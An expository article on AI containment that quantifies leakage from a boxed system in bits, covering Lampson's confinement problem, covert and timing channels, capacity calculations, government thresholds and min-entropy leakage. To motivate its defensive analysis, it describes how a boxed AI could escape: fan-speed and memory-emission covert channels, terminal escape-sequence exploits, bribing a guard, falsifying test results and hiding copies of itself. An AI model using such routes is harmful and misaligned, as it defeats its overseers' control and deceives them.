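# Measuring AI containment in bits: channel capacity, leakage bounds and graded levels

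## What it means to box an AI, and what a channel is

AI boxing means running an AI system in isolation, so that it can affect or inform the outside world only through a few permitted means. LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, describes the usual proposal as a powerful AI cut off from everything except limited communication with one human liaison. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. The box may be a restricted program on an ordinary computer, a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), or hardware with no network connection. These boxes differ in strength, and the bit, a unit of information that dates from 1948, measures part of that difference. Its use for confinement goes back to a three-page paper from 1973 about a more modest problem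 than AI.

### Lampson's bill

When Lampson (1973) wrote *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, many users shared one large computer, and a user might want to run somebody else's program on private data. In the paper, a customer gives data to a service, which is a program the customer did not write. The customer wants the result of the computation but wants the service's owner to learn nothing about the data. If the service computes badly, the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no trace, so Lampson looked for technical safeguards against it.

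Stopping the service from writing files for its owner or sending him messages is fairly straightforward. The bill is harder to control, because the owner has to receive a copy and the service can choose the amount. If the charge may be any whole number of dollars from 100 to 163, there are 64 possible bills. Since 64 is 2 to the power 6, the choice of amount can carry 6 bits, enough to tell the owner which of 64 income brackets the customer falls into. If the charge may be any sum up to $10,000, counted in cents, there are a million possible bills, and the amount can carry almost 20 bits. Lampson's estimate for bills of a suitably restricted form was "a few bits or tens of bits".

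Lampson offered two remedies. The first, which he called masking, removes the channel by letting the customer determine the bill. Industrial purchasing works this way. The vendor publishes the terms that set the price, the customer fills in the amount, and the vendor may refuse the job. Masking also applies to less obvious channels, such as a service signalling by making the whole computer run slower or faster. To prevent that, the supervisor (the part of the operating system that runs other programs) must hold the service to a pattern of activity fixed in advance, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson's second remedy, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit the channel's capacity. If the service can charge only four prices, for instance, each bill carries at most 2 bits.

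Measuring containment in bits starts from this second remedy, which a customer might have to accept for ordinary reasons. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, imagines a billing routine buried in an old proprietary program that is too costly to rewrite and legally awkward to share. The customer can check only that a bill looks plausible. She can still bound the leakage by multiplying the capacity of the channel by the number of messages. At 6 bits a bill and one bill a month, the program's owner can learn at most 72 bits in a year.

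We can set a bound of this kind only on a channel we have already found. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. One of his examples, which he credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, illustrates the difficulty. As a precaution, many systems stop one program from reading a file while another is writing it. A service can therefore signal to a second program by opening and closing a file, with "open" standing for 1 and "closed" for 0. Two more files act as clocks that keep the sender and receiver in step.

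### From a leaking program to an AI with reasons to get out

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011, later cited by its journal date of 2012) defined the "AI Confinement Problem", applying Lampson's question to AI. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had considered a superhuman AI growing up inside a simulated world from which no information leaks. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system of this sort "is impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that such a system would be pointless because a completely sealed machine would have no information about the real world and so could not help with any real problem. A useful box therefore has at least one opening. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for narrowing that opening, and claimed only that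 the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the machine.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expect a prudent team to test an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI about as capable as a human at most mental tasks), before using it. They warn that testing such a capable system may itself be dangerous. Their 2017 guidelines explain the danger by the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Such an AI would have reason to falsify its test results, hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, and break into computers on the internet. Babcock and colleagues allow that the thesis may be false, but they use it as a rough upper bound on how hard containment could be.

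Lampson's service works for an owner who is waiting for the data and knows how to decode it, but a boxed AI may have no accomplice. The person who receives its message may be an untrained technician who happens to read a log. Lampson guarded only the customer's data, whereas Babcock and colleagues also want to guard the tests, the monitoring and the hardware, so they consider unplugging the network cable insufficient.

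Schroeder de Witt points out that an ordinary leaky program has no reason to prefer the most damaging part of a customer's record to an arbitrary fragment, while an agent that reasons about consequences can use its few bits to send exactly the most damaging part. The channel's capacity is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the sender's aims, and Lampson had already set out to confine "an arbitrary program", including hostile ones. But when the sender may want to get out, it is no longer safe to hope that it will leave much of the capacity unused.

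### Permitted, covert and side channels

A channel is any path by which what happens inside the box can make a difference to what somebody observes outside it.

A permitted channel is an output the designers intend, such as an answer on the operator's screen. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to communicate. Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of computation that reveals information, whether or not anyone intends it to. For instance, an encryption program runs slightly faster when the data it needs is already in the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, so another program on the same machine with access to a clock can learn something about the secret key.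 Babcock's slides for a talk titled *The AGI Containment Problem* list such an attack on AES, a standard cipher, between programs that virtualization was supposed to isolate from each other.

The same physical effect can serve as a side channel or as a covert one. A computer's memory gives off faint radio interference as it works, and an eavesdropper may learn something from it with luck and patience. The slides also describe GSMem, a 2015 technique in which a program deliberately reads and writes memory in a pattern that a reprogrammed mobile phone can pick up as a signal, even though the computer has no network connection. The interference is then a covert channel, which usually conveys more information than a side channel because a deliberate sender can repeat the message and choose a code that survives the noise.

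Authors disagree on the labels. Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and files and locks as storage channels, and reserved "covert" for channels such as the load on the system. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, counts locks, system load and power consumption as covert. Schroeder de Witt calls the bill itself a covert channel. It seems clearest to treat the bill as a permitted channel with a hidden message in it, since everyone intends the amount to reach the owner but only the service intends it to carry the income bracket. The 64 possible amounts carry 6 bits whichever label is used. The count must include every channel, and the definition of a "contained machine" in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* helps because it requires that neither the way the machine computes nor its output leaks classified information.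 A designer who checks only the output will miss channels such as the fan.

### Three events that go by the name of escape

People say an AI has escaped when information leaves the box, when the AI's code comes to run on a computer outside it, or when a person outside acts on the AI's behalf, by releasing it or by doing what it asks. A count of bits directly describes only the information that leaves.

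For code that runs outside, the bit count is sometimes a good guide. If the whole AI has to travel through one channel, its size divided by the channel's rate is the minimum time needed to copy it. But a short message can also set off something much larger. The terminal windows where programmers read text obey "escape sequences", special characters that change colours or move the cursor. Babcock's slides list past flaws in xterm, a widely used terminal program, that allowed displayed text to run commands on the reader's machine. If an operator's terminal had such a flaw, opening a one-line answer of a few hundred bits could have started a program of the AI's choosing.

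The connection between a message's size and its effect is even looser when the recipient is a person. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that applies Lampson's rules to AI, mentions an AI that offers to cure a guard's relative of an incurable disease in exchange for its freedom. "I can cure your child" is 21 characters long, or 168 bits at eight bits a character, but that count doesn't predict whether the guard will let the AI out.

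### Entropy, mutual information and capacity from one coin

The bits in these examples came from counting possible messages. Counting is not enough when some messages are more likely than others or when noise garbles them. Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, provides the tools for those cases. It defines the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Shannon treated the meaning of the message as irrelevant to the engineering, which made the theory general but also means that a bit counts the same whether it is part of a bribe or a weather report.

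Suppose a boxed program sees the result of a coin flip, X, which an observer outside would like to know. Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty beforehand:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible results, and p(x) is the probability of each. For a fair coin, H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, H is 0.47 bits, because the observer can already guess the result fairly well.

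Now let the program signal with the fan, fast for heads and slow for tails. The observer hears a speed, Y, but the room is noisy and one time in four he hears the wrong one. Mutual information is the average amount by which hearing Y reduces his uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left after he listens. With a fair coin, hearing "fast" now means heads with probability ¾ and tails with probability ¼, which leaves an entropy of −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.81 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. In a silent room it would be 1 bit. If he misheard half the time it would be zero, because what he heard would be independent of the coin.

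Mutual information depends on what the sender feeds into the channel as well as on the channel. Replace the fair coin with the one that lands heads nine times in ten, keep the same fan and the same noise, and the figure falls to 0.07 bits. To describe the box itself, and not one particular use of it, a designer takes the sender's best case:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x)

This maximum is the channel capacity. For the noisy fan the even split is the best choice, so C = 0.19 bits per use. Multiplying by the number of uses per second gives the capacity in bits per second. Shannon showed that, with suitable coding, a sender can get messages through with as few errors as it likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it. In the long run, every thousand readings of the fan can carry about 189 bits, a little more than the offer to the guard requires. Lampson had already observed that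 a suitable code would get data out through system load however small the effect on performance, provided it was not zero.

### What a number is for

A perfectly sealed box is useless, as Chalmers saw. There is also no general test for safe programs. *On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm humans. The proof does not rule out answering that question for a particular program. A box with an opening can be tighter or looser, so anyone who builds one needs a way to tell how tight it is.

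Capacity does this for the part of the problem that is information getting out. If the observer can hear the fan once a second, the channel runs at 0.19 bits per second. If a baffle or an imposed delay limits him to once every thousand seconds, the rate is a thousand times lower, and the second box is better by that factor. Regulators can set limits in the same unit. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, required class B2 systems to avoid any covert storage channel faster than one bit per second.

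Even a slow channel may leak too much. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) analyses a channel just like the slow fan, with one signal every thousand seconds and a quarter of the signals wrong. A spy waits about seventeen minutes for each signal and needs around five hours to be 99 per cent sure of the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Proctor and Neumann argued that slowness only postpones a compromise, and they thought most installations should eliminate covert channels. They made an exception for secrets that expire before they can get out, and for those secrets operators can use the channel's capacity to work out when a box is too weak. At the slow fan's capacity, a 128-bit encryption key takes just under eight days to leak, so a spy would get only a fraction of a key that is changed every morning but all of one that is changed once a year.

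## Channel capacity: the long-run rate of a covert channel

A fan that signals once a second has the same capacity in bits per second as in bits per signal. In many covert channels, some signals take longer to send than others. A program that signals by making its neighbour wait, for example, can send short waits faster than long ones, so it will use more short waits when it needs to send quickly. To find the highest rate such a program can reach, we have to count messages by how long they take.

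### Counting messages by their length

Shannon defined the capacity of a noiseless channel, one in which the receiver never mistakes a signal, as

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t grows without limit

where N(t) is the number of different messages that take time t to send. A teletype is the easy case. It has 32 symbols of equal duration, so each symbol carries 5 bits, and a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second.

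*Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) illustrates a channel with signals of unequal duration, using a chess program on a shared computer. The program answers in 1 millisecond when it has one player and in 2 milliseconds when it has more. One user, Low, plays chess and times the answers. Another user, High, knows secrets that Low may not see, and the system blocks every ordinary way of passing them on. High can still signal to Low by joining the chess or staying out of it, because this changes the response time Low measures.

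Call a millisecond a tick. Every message that lasts t ticks ends either with a short signal, after a message of t − 1 ticks, or with a long one, after a message of t − 2 ticks. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

which produces the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In 10 ticks High can choose among 89 messages, which is 6.48 bits, or 0.648 bits per tick. Over 100 ticks the rate is 0.690. To find the limit, suppose that N(t) grows like xᵗ for some number x. Putting that into the equation and dividing by xᵗ gives

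1/x + 1/x² = 1

The positive solution is x = 1.618, the golden ratio, and C = log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per tick. High can therefore send 694 bits per second through the chess program. High has to make 62 per cent of the signals short to reach that rate. An even mix of short and long signals would take 1.5 ticks per bit on average, or only 0.667 bits per tick.

Moskowitz and Miller also fix a small gap in Shannon's definition. If the two signals take 2 and 4 ticks, no message lasts an odd number of ticks, so the ratio in the definition never converges. They use the highest value that the ratio keeps returning to, and prove that the equation for x still gives the capacity.

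They also note that the capacity depends on how the sender uses the flaw. Suppose High can also stretch the answer to 3 ticks. The equation gains a term, 1/x³, and the capacity rises to 0.879 bits per tick. As more delays become possible, the capacity approaches 1 bit per tick. An analyst who assumes two signals has therefore found only a lower bound on the flaw's capacity.

### Millen's method and the Xenix figures

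In many real channels, the time a symbol takes to send depends on the symbol before it. Shannon also covered this case, with a theorem about channels that move between states. In 1989 the security researcher Jonathan Millen applied that theorem to covert channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, NCSC-TG-030, 1993), a US government document for makers and evaluators of secure computers, works through his method on two channels in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix.

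The first channel uses the inode table, a table of limited size in which the system records each file in use. The sender makes sure the table is full to send a 1 and has room to send a 0. The receiver then tries to open a file, which fails if the table is full. The second channel uses an "upgraded" directory, one at the sender's higher level of secrecy. Unix does not delete a directory that has anything in it, so the sender puts a file in the directory for a 1 or leaves it empty for a 0, and the receiver tries to delete it.

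If the last symbol was a 1, the table is already full, and the sender does nothing to send another 1. There are therefore four durations to measure, one for each pair of consecutive symbols. The guide calculates each one from the times of the individual system calls on an IBM PS/2 computer, plus 6 milliseconds for passing control from sender to receiver and back.

| Symbol sent | Inode table | Upgraded directory |
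|---|---|---|
| 1 after a 1 | 18 ms | 3,026 ms |
| 0 after a 1 | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| 0 after a 0 | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| 1 after a 0 | 30 ms | 3,056 ms |

Call these a, b, d and c, from top to bottom. As with the chess program, we write down how many messages of length t can start from each state, which now gives two linked equations. If both counts grow like xᵗ, the equations have a solution only when

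(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾

For the inode table, the largest solution is x = 1.03356. Its base-2 logarithm gives a capacity of 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds.

The published result for the upgraded directory is 0.512 bits per second, but this looks like a slip. The guide's own solution, x = 1.00051598, satisfies the equation, and its logarithm gives 0.744 bits per second. A cruder method in the same guide, which divides one second by the average time per symbol for an even mix of 0s and 1s, gives 0.572. This method cannot give a rate above the true maximum, so 0.512 must be too low. The method is less accurate here than for the inode table, where it gives 47.28, because a 1 now takes over six times as long as a 0, and a clever sender would send far more 0s.

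All these figures are maxima. The National Computer Security Center tells analysts to estimate cautiously by assuming that the receiver reads every signal correctly, that only the sender and receiver are running, and that synchronizing the two takes no time. Analysts should also time the fastest suitable system calls and use the lowest of many measurements of process-switching time. Other processes can cut the rate by up to 75 per cent on a busy machine, but the machine may not be busy when the sender transmits. The results also apply only to the computer measured, since the capacity would double if every operation took half as long.

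The definition is not cautious in one respect. Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel that passes a fixed amount of information and then closes has zero capacity, however much it passed.

### What noise does to the rate

In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen studied noise on a machine simple enough to solve completely. It has two states, 0 and 1, and one command, "flip", which any user may give. The receiver looks at the state from time to time. If only the sender has been flipping, the state shows whether the number of flips was odd or even, which is one bit. If other users have also been flipping, the receiver will sometimes read the wrong bit.

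Like the fan in the noisy room, this is a binary symmetric channel, in which a 0 turns into a 1 as often as a 1 turns into a 0. If a share q of the signals arrives wrong, the capacity is

C = 1 − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. With 20 per cent errors, H(0.2) = 0.72, so 0.28 bits per use remain. An error rate of one in five therefore removes almost three-quarters of the capacity.

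The formula applies only if the receiver cannot tell what the noise was. If the receiver knows how often the other users flipped, or controls those users, it can subtract their flips and recover the whole bit. Noise that looks random to the operator but follows a pattern the receiver can work out gives no protection.

Noise affects the signals in a timing channel less evenly. In *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992), the signals again take 1 and 2 ticks, but other users compete for the machine and can delay its answers. A delay can make a short signal look long, but never the reverse. In the simpler of the paper's two schemes, Low asks for an answer every two ticks, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits per tick without noise. If half of the short signals arrive late, the formula gives 0.16 bits per tick, a loss of about two-thirds. If half of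 the long signals were also mistaken for short ones, the capacity would be zero, as with the fan.

### How fast is too fast

The Orange Book's figures for acceptable rates come from its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, and they were advice, not requirements. The section calls a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem appropriate to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it that fast. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings because every large system has slow channels deep in its design, and removing them is expensive. Between these figures, developers had to weigh leakage against performance. The section also recommends that operators be able to audit any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, since auditing need not slow the system down.

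At 1 bit per second, a channel delivers 86,400 bits in a day. That is 10.8 kB, enough for about 1,800 words of plain text. At 100 bits per second, it would deliver just over a megabyte. A day's leak at the acceptable rate is too small to hold a typical database but large enough to hold many passwords.

The National Computer Security Center conceded in 1993 that no specific policy justified these thresholds, and gave two examples to show how widely the right limit could vary. In the first, a computer processes 10,000 satellite pictures of crops, each of about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about 200 seconds to leak one picture, so in an hour it leaks 18, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, which the Center judged a negligible threat. In the second, the computer produces 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key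 in under 11 minutes. To keep a key safe for its working life, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate judged negligible for the pictures.

The satellite example is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that 0.2 per cent of the pictures would account for 0.2 per cent of the damage. That is fair for an arbitrary sample, but not for a sender that chooses which pictures to send, as Schroeder de Witt describes.

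The figure of 100 bits per second is also outdated. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), traced it to the ASR-33 teletype, which had almost disappeared by then. He pointed out that channels in shared hardware ran at thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. Even a channel of 1 bit per second, he noted, would soon leak a 512-bit key (in about eight and a half minutes).

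Current US rules leave the number open. The federal catalogue of security controls, in the text that CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, asks organisations to identify their covert channels and estimate the maximum rate of each, but places this control in none of its standard baselines. A further control, which Tenable's *Maximum Bandwidth* quotes from an earlier edition, has the organisation reduce those rates to values that it sets for itself. ("Bandwidth" in this literature usually means capacity in bits per second.)

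### Ways to cut capacity, and their price

A covert channel of this kind needs a resource that the sender and receiver share, so a designer can partition the resource, giving each of them a fixed portion of memory or a separate table. The inode table channel disappears if the sender cannot fill the receiver's part of the table. Partitioning wastes space, because one side may run out while the other has plenty. Some resources, such as the wires between processor and memory, cannot be partitioned, so the designer has to divide time instead, letting programs run together only if they have the same level of secrecy. In the worst case, where every waiting program has a different level, all the processors but one are idle.

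Adding delay slows a covert channel but doesn't remove it. Millen described an adjustable setting that adds some milliseconds to every system call, which can bring the rate as low as the operator likes but also slows all other work. It is better to delay only the error reporting that the inode table is full. The table is seldom full in ordinary use, so honest users will hardly notice. The 3-second refusals in the upgraded directory channel may come from a similar delay, since a successful deletion takes only 0.18 seconds.

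A designer who assumes that the sender uses as many 1s as 0s will choose too short a delay. Under that assumption, a delay of about 2 seconds per refusal would reduce the inode table channel from 47.63 bits per second to 1. But only the 1s involve a refusal, so a sender who switches to mostly 0s still gets 2.5 bits per second according to Millen's equation. Bringing the capacity down to 1 takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

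Delay is also unsuitable for channels that work through everyday operations. Unix systems used to number new processes in order, so a receiver could start two processes and see from their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. Such channels ran at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and slowing process creation would have slowed the system for everyone. Adding noise by assigning the numbers at random makes the channel's capacity negligible, with almost no loss of performance.

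Other kinds of noise slow the system more. "Fuzzy time" makes the clocks that programs can read slightly and randomly wrong, which disrupts many timing channels at once. On a VAX, a common minicomputer of the period, it reduced performance by 5 to 6 per cent. A system can also run spurious processes to disturb the channels. These cut the rate of typical channels by up to 75 per cent, but they use computing time that others could have used. A 75 per cent cut would still leave the inode table channel at about 12 bits per second. Moskowitz and Miller suggested in their 1992 paper that the system could measure how busy it is and start background work only when the load is too light to keep a channel under its limit. To set this up, a designer must first calculate the channel's capacity.

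The capacity left after such measures, called the residual capacity, sometimes cannot be zero. Son and Alves-Foss studied rate-monotonic scheduling, a common way to share a processor among tasks with deadlines. They proved that in some configurations the system cannot completely close a timing channel and still meet its timing constraints.

Auditing a covert channel does not reduce its capacity. It may deter a human spy who fears being caught, but audit records are limited as evidence because the same system calls serve both innocent and covert purposes. The sender can also encrypt the message, so an auditor who spots the leak may never learn what leaked. Some timing channels, such as those that arise from competition for memory, are impractical to audit.

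### What a list of capacities leaves out

The method gives an analyst a list of channels and a rate for each. The most obvious danger, which Lampson saw, is that the list omits a channel. The Center recommended searching a system's source code, because manuals and informal specifications can leave channels undiscovered, but some channels do not appear in the code either. When two processors share a path to memory, a program on one can slow a program on the other by using memory, and the second program can detect this by timing a fixed set of instructions. Giving each processor its own cache does not remove the channel, because the programs can fill their caches and keep competing for the shared path.

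Using several channels together can also make each one faster, because the sender and receiver need to synchronise only once for the whole group. As a rough guide, the Center suggests setting the time for switching between programs to zero and adding up the rates of channels that run in parallel. Leaving out the 6 milliseconds of switching raises the cruder formula's estimate for the inode table channel from 47 to 66 bits per second. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below the Orange Book's figure of 1, but together they could carry at least 9 bits per second. The Orange Book did not require anyone to consider channels in combination, but the Center thought evaluators should.

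Adding up the rates of separate channels can miss a leak. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, constructed a system with two secret inputs and three public outputs, each 0 or 1. At each clock tick, the system reads the inputs and produces random outputs with probabilities that depend on the inputs. Whatever the inputs are, any single output is 0 or 1 equally often, and any two outputs show all four combinations equally often. Every channel that leaves out one of the outputs therefore has zero capacity, and an analyst who added up the capacities of all these channels would report no leak.

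Information leaks through whether the three outputs contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The number is odd 28 per cent of the time with one setting of the inputs and 87.5 per cent of the time with another. A sender who switches between those two settings can transmit about 0.29 bits per tick, roughly what a binary channel with a 20 per cent error rate carries per use.

Browne separated the question of whether the analyst has found enough channels from the question of how much they carry together. He proved a test for the first. A set of channels is complete if watching all of them together reveals as much about the secrets as watching the system's entire output, and adding channels to a complete set reveals nothing more. In his example, a short list of zero-capacity channels can pass the test if together they cover all three outputs, while a longer list that omits the second output fails.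 The analyst does not need to find every channel, but must still work out the joint capacity of those in the set, which Browne left to other methods. The test also assumes that the model of the system's output leaves nothing out. If the model covers the screen and the files but omits the speed of the fan, a set of channels can pass as complete even though information still leaks through the fan.

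## Leakage from short messages and single guesses

Capacity measures what a channel can carry in the long run, but a short secret needs only a short time to get out. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick, its second in 2, its third in 4 and its nth in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ticks. The channel is noiseless. Sending n bits takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks

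which makes the average rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero. Even so, the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without an error, and a longer message will also get through if the receiver can wait for it.

His wait depends on how long the secret is. If a tick is a millisecond, 10 bits take about a second, and a ten-digit telephone number (34 bits) takes 199 days. A 128-bit encryption key would take about 10²⁸ years. A capacity of zero therefore describes the danger to the key fairly, but it is very misleading if the secret is a yes-or-no answer, which leaks in the first millisecond.

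### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a further test, the small message criterion, to use alongside capacity. A system's owners decide what leakage they will tolerate, based on the length of the leaked message in bits, how long it takes to leak, and how accurately it arrives. Moskowitz and Kang gave no thresholds. They expected owners to set their own and to make them stricter for more sensitive secrets.

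Proctor and Neumann's calculation for the slow fan already has this form, giving 1 bit in about five hours at 99 per cent accuracy. That leak would be intolerable to a company keeping secret whether it will announce a merger tomorrow, but it might not worry the owner of a long technical manual.

The criterion needs a more careful definition of accuracy. If each bit of a 10-bit message arrives correctly nine times in ten, the whole message arrives intact only 35 per cent of the time. Accuracy per bit matters more for a photograph, which is still recognisable with a tenth of its bits wrong, while the chance of getting every bit right matters more for a password.

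A system can meet a limit on capacity and still fail the small message criterion, so designers may need different countermeasures. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a payroll database in which hours worked are open to ordinary users but pay is secret. The open part sends the secret part a request to calculate the week's pay, then resets the hours to zero. If the secret part acknowledges the request, it can signal through the timing of its reply. If it never replies, the open part cannot confirm that the request arrived, and may reset the hours of somebody who has not been paid.

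Their solution was a device they called the pump, which sits between the two parts. The pump stores each request and acknowledges it after a random delay based on the secret part's recent average reply time. A program in the secret part can still raise the average by replying slowly, but a single slow reply changes it little. Moskowitz and Kang report that the pump makes it very difficult to send even the smallest message quickly, and that it does not slow ordinary traffic when the two parts work at about the same speed.

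In *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, Carrara and Adams (2016) classify systems by the kind of leak that harms them. A small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise a fixed-source system, such as a computer that holds one long-lived key. A continuous-source system, such as one that processes a stream of satellite pictures, is harmed only if information leaks at a high enough rate for as long as the system runs. Carrara and Adams argue that Shannon's capacity is the wrong measure of risk, particularly for fixed-source systems, and propose steganographic capacity instead, named after the practice of hiding messages in innocent material. A boxed AI could belong to both classes, since the same computer may hold a password and a large archive.

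### One guess at a secret

For a fixed-source system, we need to know what an observer can do with a single leak. Researchers studying leaky programs used to measure this mainly with mutual information. In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith objected that an attacker may need only one correct guess, and that mutual information is a poor guide to the chance of making it. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University course slides, reproduces the main part of Smith's argument.

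Smith compared two programs that read a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely, and publish a result. If k is 16, the secret is the size of a 128-bit encryption key. The all-or-nothing program publishes the whole secret when it is a multiple of 8, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The fixed-slice program always publishes only the last k + 1 bits of the secret, or 17 bits when k is 16.

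Neither program adds any randomness, so the mutual information between key and output is just the entropy of the output. For the fixed-slice program, that is 17 bits. The all-or-nothing program publishes a 1 with probability 7/8, and each of the 2¹²⁵ multiples of 8 with probability 1/2¹²⁸, which gives

⅞ log₂(8/7) + ⅛ × 128 = 0.169 + 16 = 16.169 bits

or k + 0.169 in general. By this measure, the fixed-slice program is slightly worse. But an observer of the all-or-nothing program learns the whole key one time in eight, while an observer of the fixed-slice program must still guess 111 unknown bits. His chance of getting them right in one try is 1 in 2¹¹¹, or about 1 in 10³³.

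Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. He called a secret's highest single probability its vulnerability, since an observer with one guess will choose the likeliest value:

V(X) = max p(x)

After seeing an output Y, the observer chooses the value that is now likeliest. The average of his chances over all the outputs is

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which his chance has risen:

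L = log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)]

The name comes from min-entropy, log₂ 1/V(X), which expresses vulnerability in bits. When a program adds no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The all-or-nothing program has 2¹²⁵ + 1 outputs and the fixed-slice program has 2¹⁷.

| | All-or-nothing program | Fixed-slice program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 16.17 bits | 17 bits |
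| Chance of guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 125 bits | 17 bits |

Mutual information supports some guarantees, but they are too weak to distinguish these programs. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the observer's chance of guessing wrong, based on the uncertainty that remains after the leak. For the all-or-nothing program, the bound is 86.6 per cent, close to the true 87.5 per cent. For the fixed-slice program, it is only 85.9 per cent, although the observer is almost certain to guess wrong.

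An analyst who had calculated capacity would have ranked the programs correctly. The all-or-nothing program has a capacity of about 125 bits per run, the same as its min-entropy leakage. Smith proved that the two measures agree whenever the program adds no randomness and all secrets are equally likely. The mutual information was low because seven keys in eight produce the same uninformative output. Capacity is higher because it assumes the sender's best choice of inputs, and a sender who could choose the key would avoid the uninformative ones.

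Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences in risk. Smith considered a third program, which always publishes all but the last three bits of the key. Like the all-or-nothing program, it leaks 125 bits and leaves the observer a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the key. If the observer can try eight times, the third program is worse, because he is certain to find the key. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because its observer knows whether he has the key and can avoid guessing when he doesn't. Smith concluded that a single number was unlikely to capture such a range of threats, but he thought that the risk from one guess was a basic enough concern to build on. An observer with m guesses is at most m times as likely to succeed as an observer with one, so a secret that is very safe against one guess is also fairly safe against ten.

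Min-entropy leakage can also make a small leak look large. Suppose a password is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, and a program reports whether somebody has typed the right one. Seeing one report raises an observer's chance of guessing the password from one in a million to two in a million. That doubling counts as 1 bit of min-entropy leakage, although the mutual information is only 0.00002 bits.

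### The most that k bits can do

The length of a message limits how much it can help the person who receives it. Suppose somebody outside the box receives a message of k bits and then acts on it. He succeeds if he achieves his goal, such as guessing a key or opening a safe. Let q be his chance of success with the message, and p the best chance he could have had without it.

One thing he could have done without the message is make it up. He tosses a coin k times, treats the results as the message and acts accordingly. Whatever the real message is, the invented one matches it with probability 1/2ᵏ, and when it does, he succeeds with probability q. His best chance without the message must therefore be at least q/2ᵏ. Rearranging gives

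q ≤ 2ᵏ × p

A 20-bit message can raise the receiver's chance of guessing correctly by a factor of at most 1,048,576. If he had one chance in a billion without the message, he has at most about one in a thousand with it. With a 10-bit message, he would have at most about one in a million.

The bound holds regardless of the sender's intelligence or motives, and regardless of any code the sender and receiver agreed on in advance. This makes it well suited to boxing an AI whose abilities nobody can measure. No tighter bound of this kind is possible, because the 17 bits from the fixed-slice program raise the chance of guessing the key by a factor of exactly 2¹⁷.

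The number k has to cover everything the receiver can observe. If the sender may also send fewer than 20 bits, or none at all, there are 2,097,151 possible messages, and k is almost 21. If the message always has 20 bits but the receiver can distinguish a thousand arrival times, there are over a billion possible observations. The bound then no longer rules out that a receiver who started with one chance in a billion could be certain to guess correctly. The bits in successive messages add up, so two 20-bit messages count as 40 bits.

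### Gain functions and min-capacity

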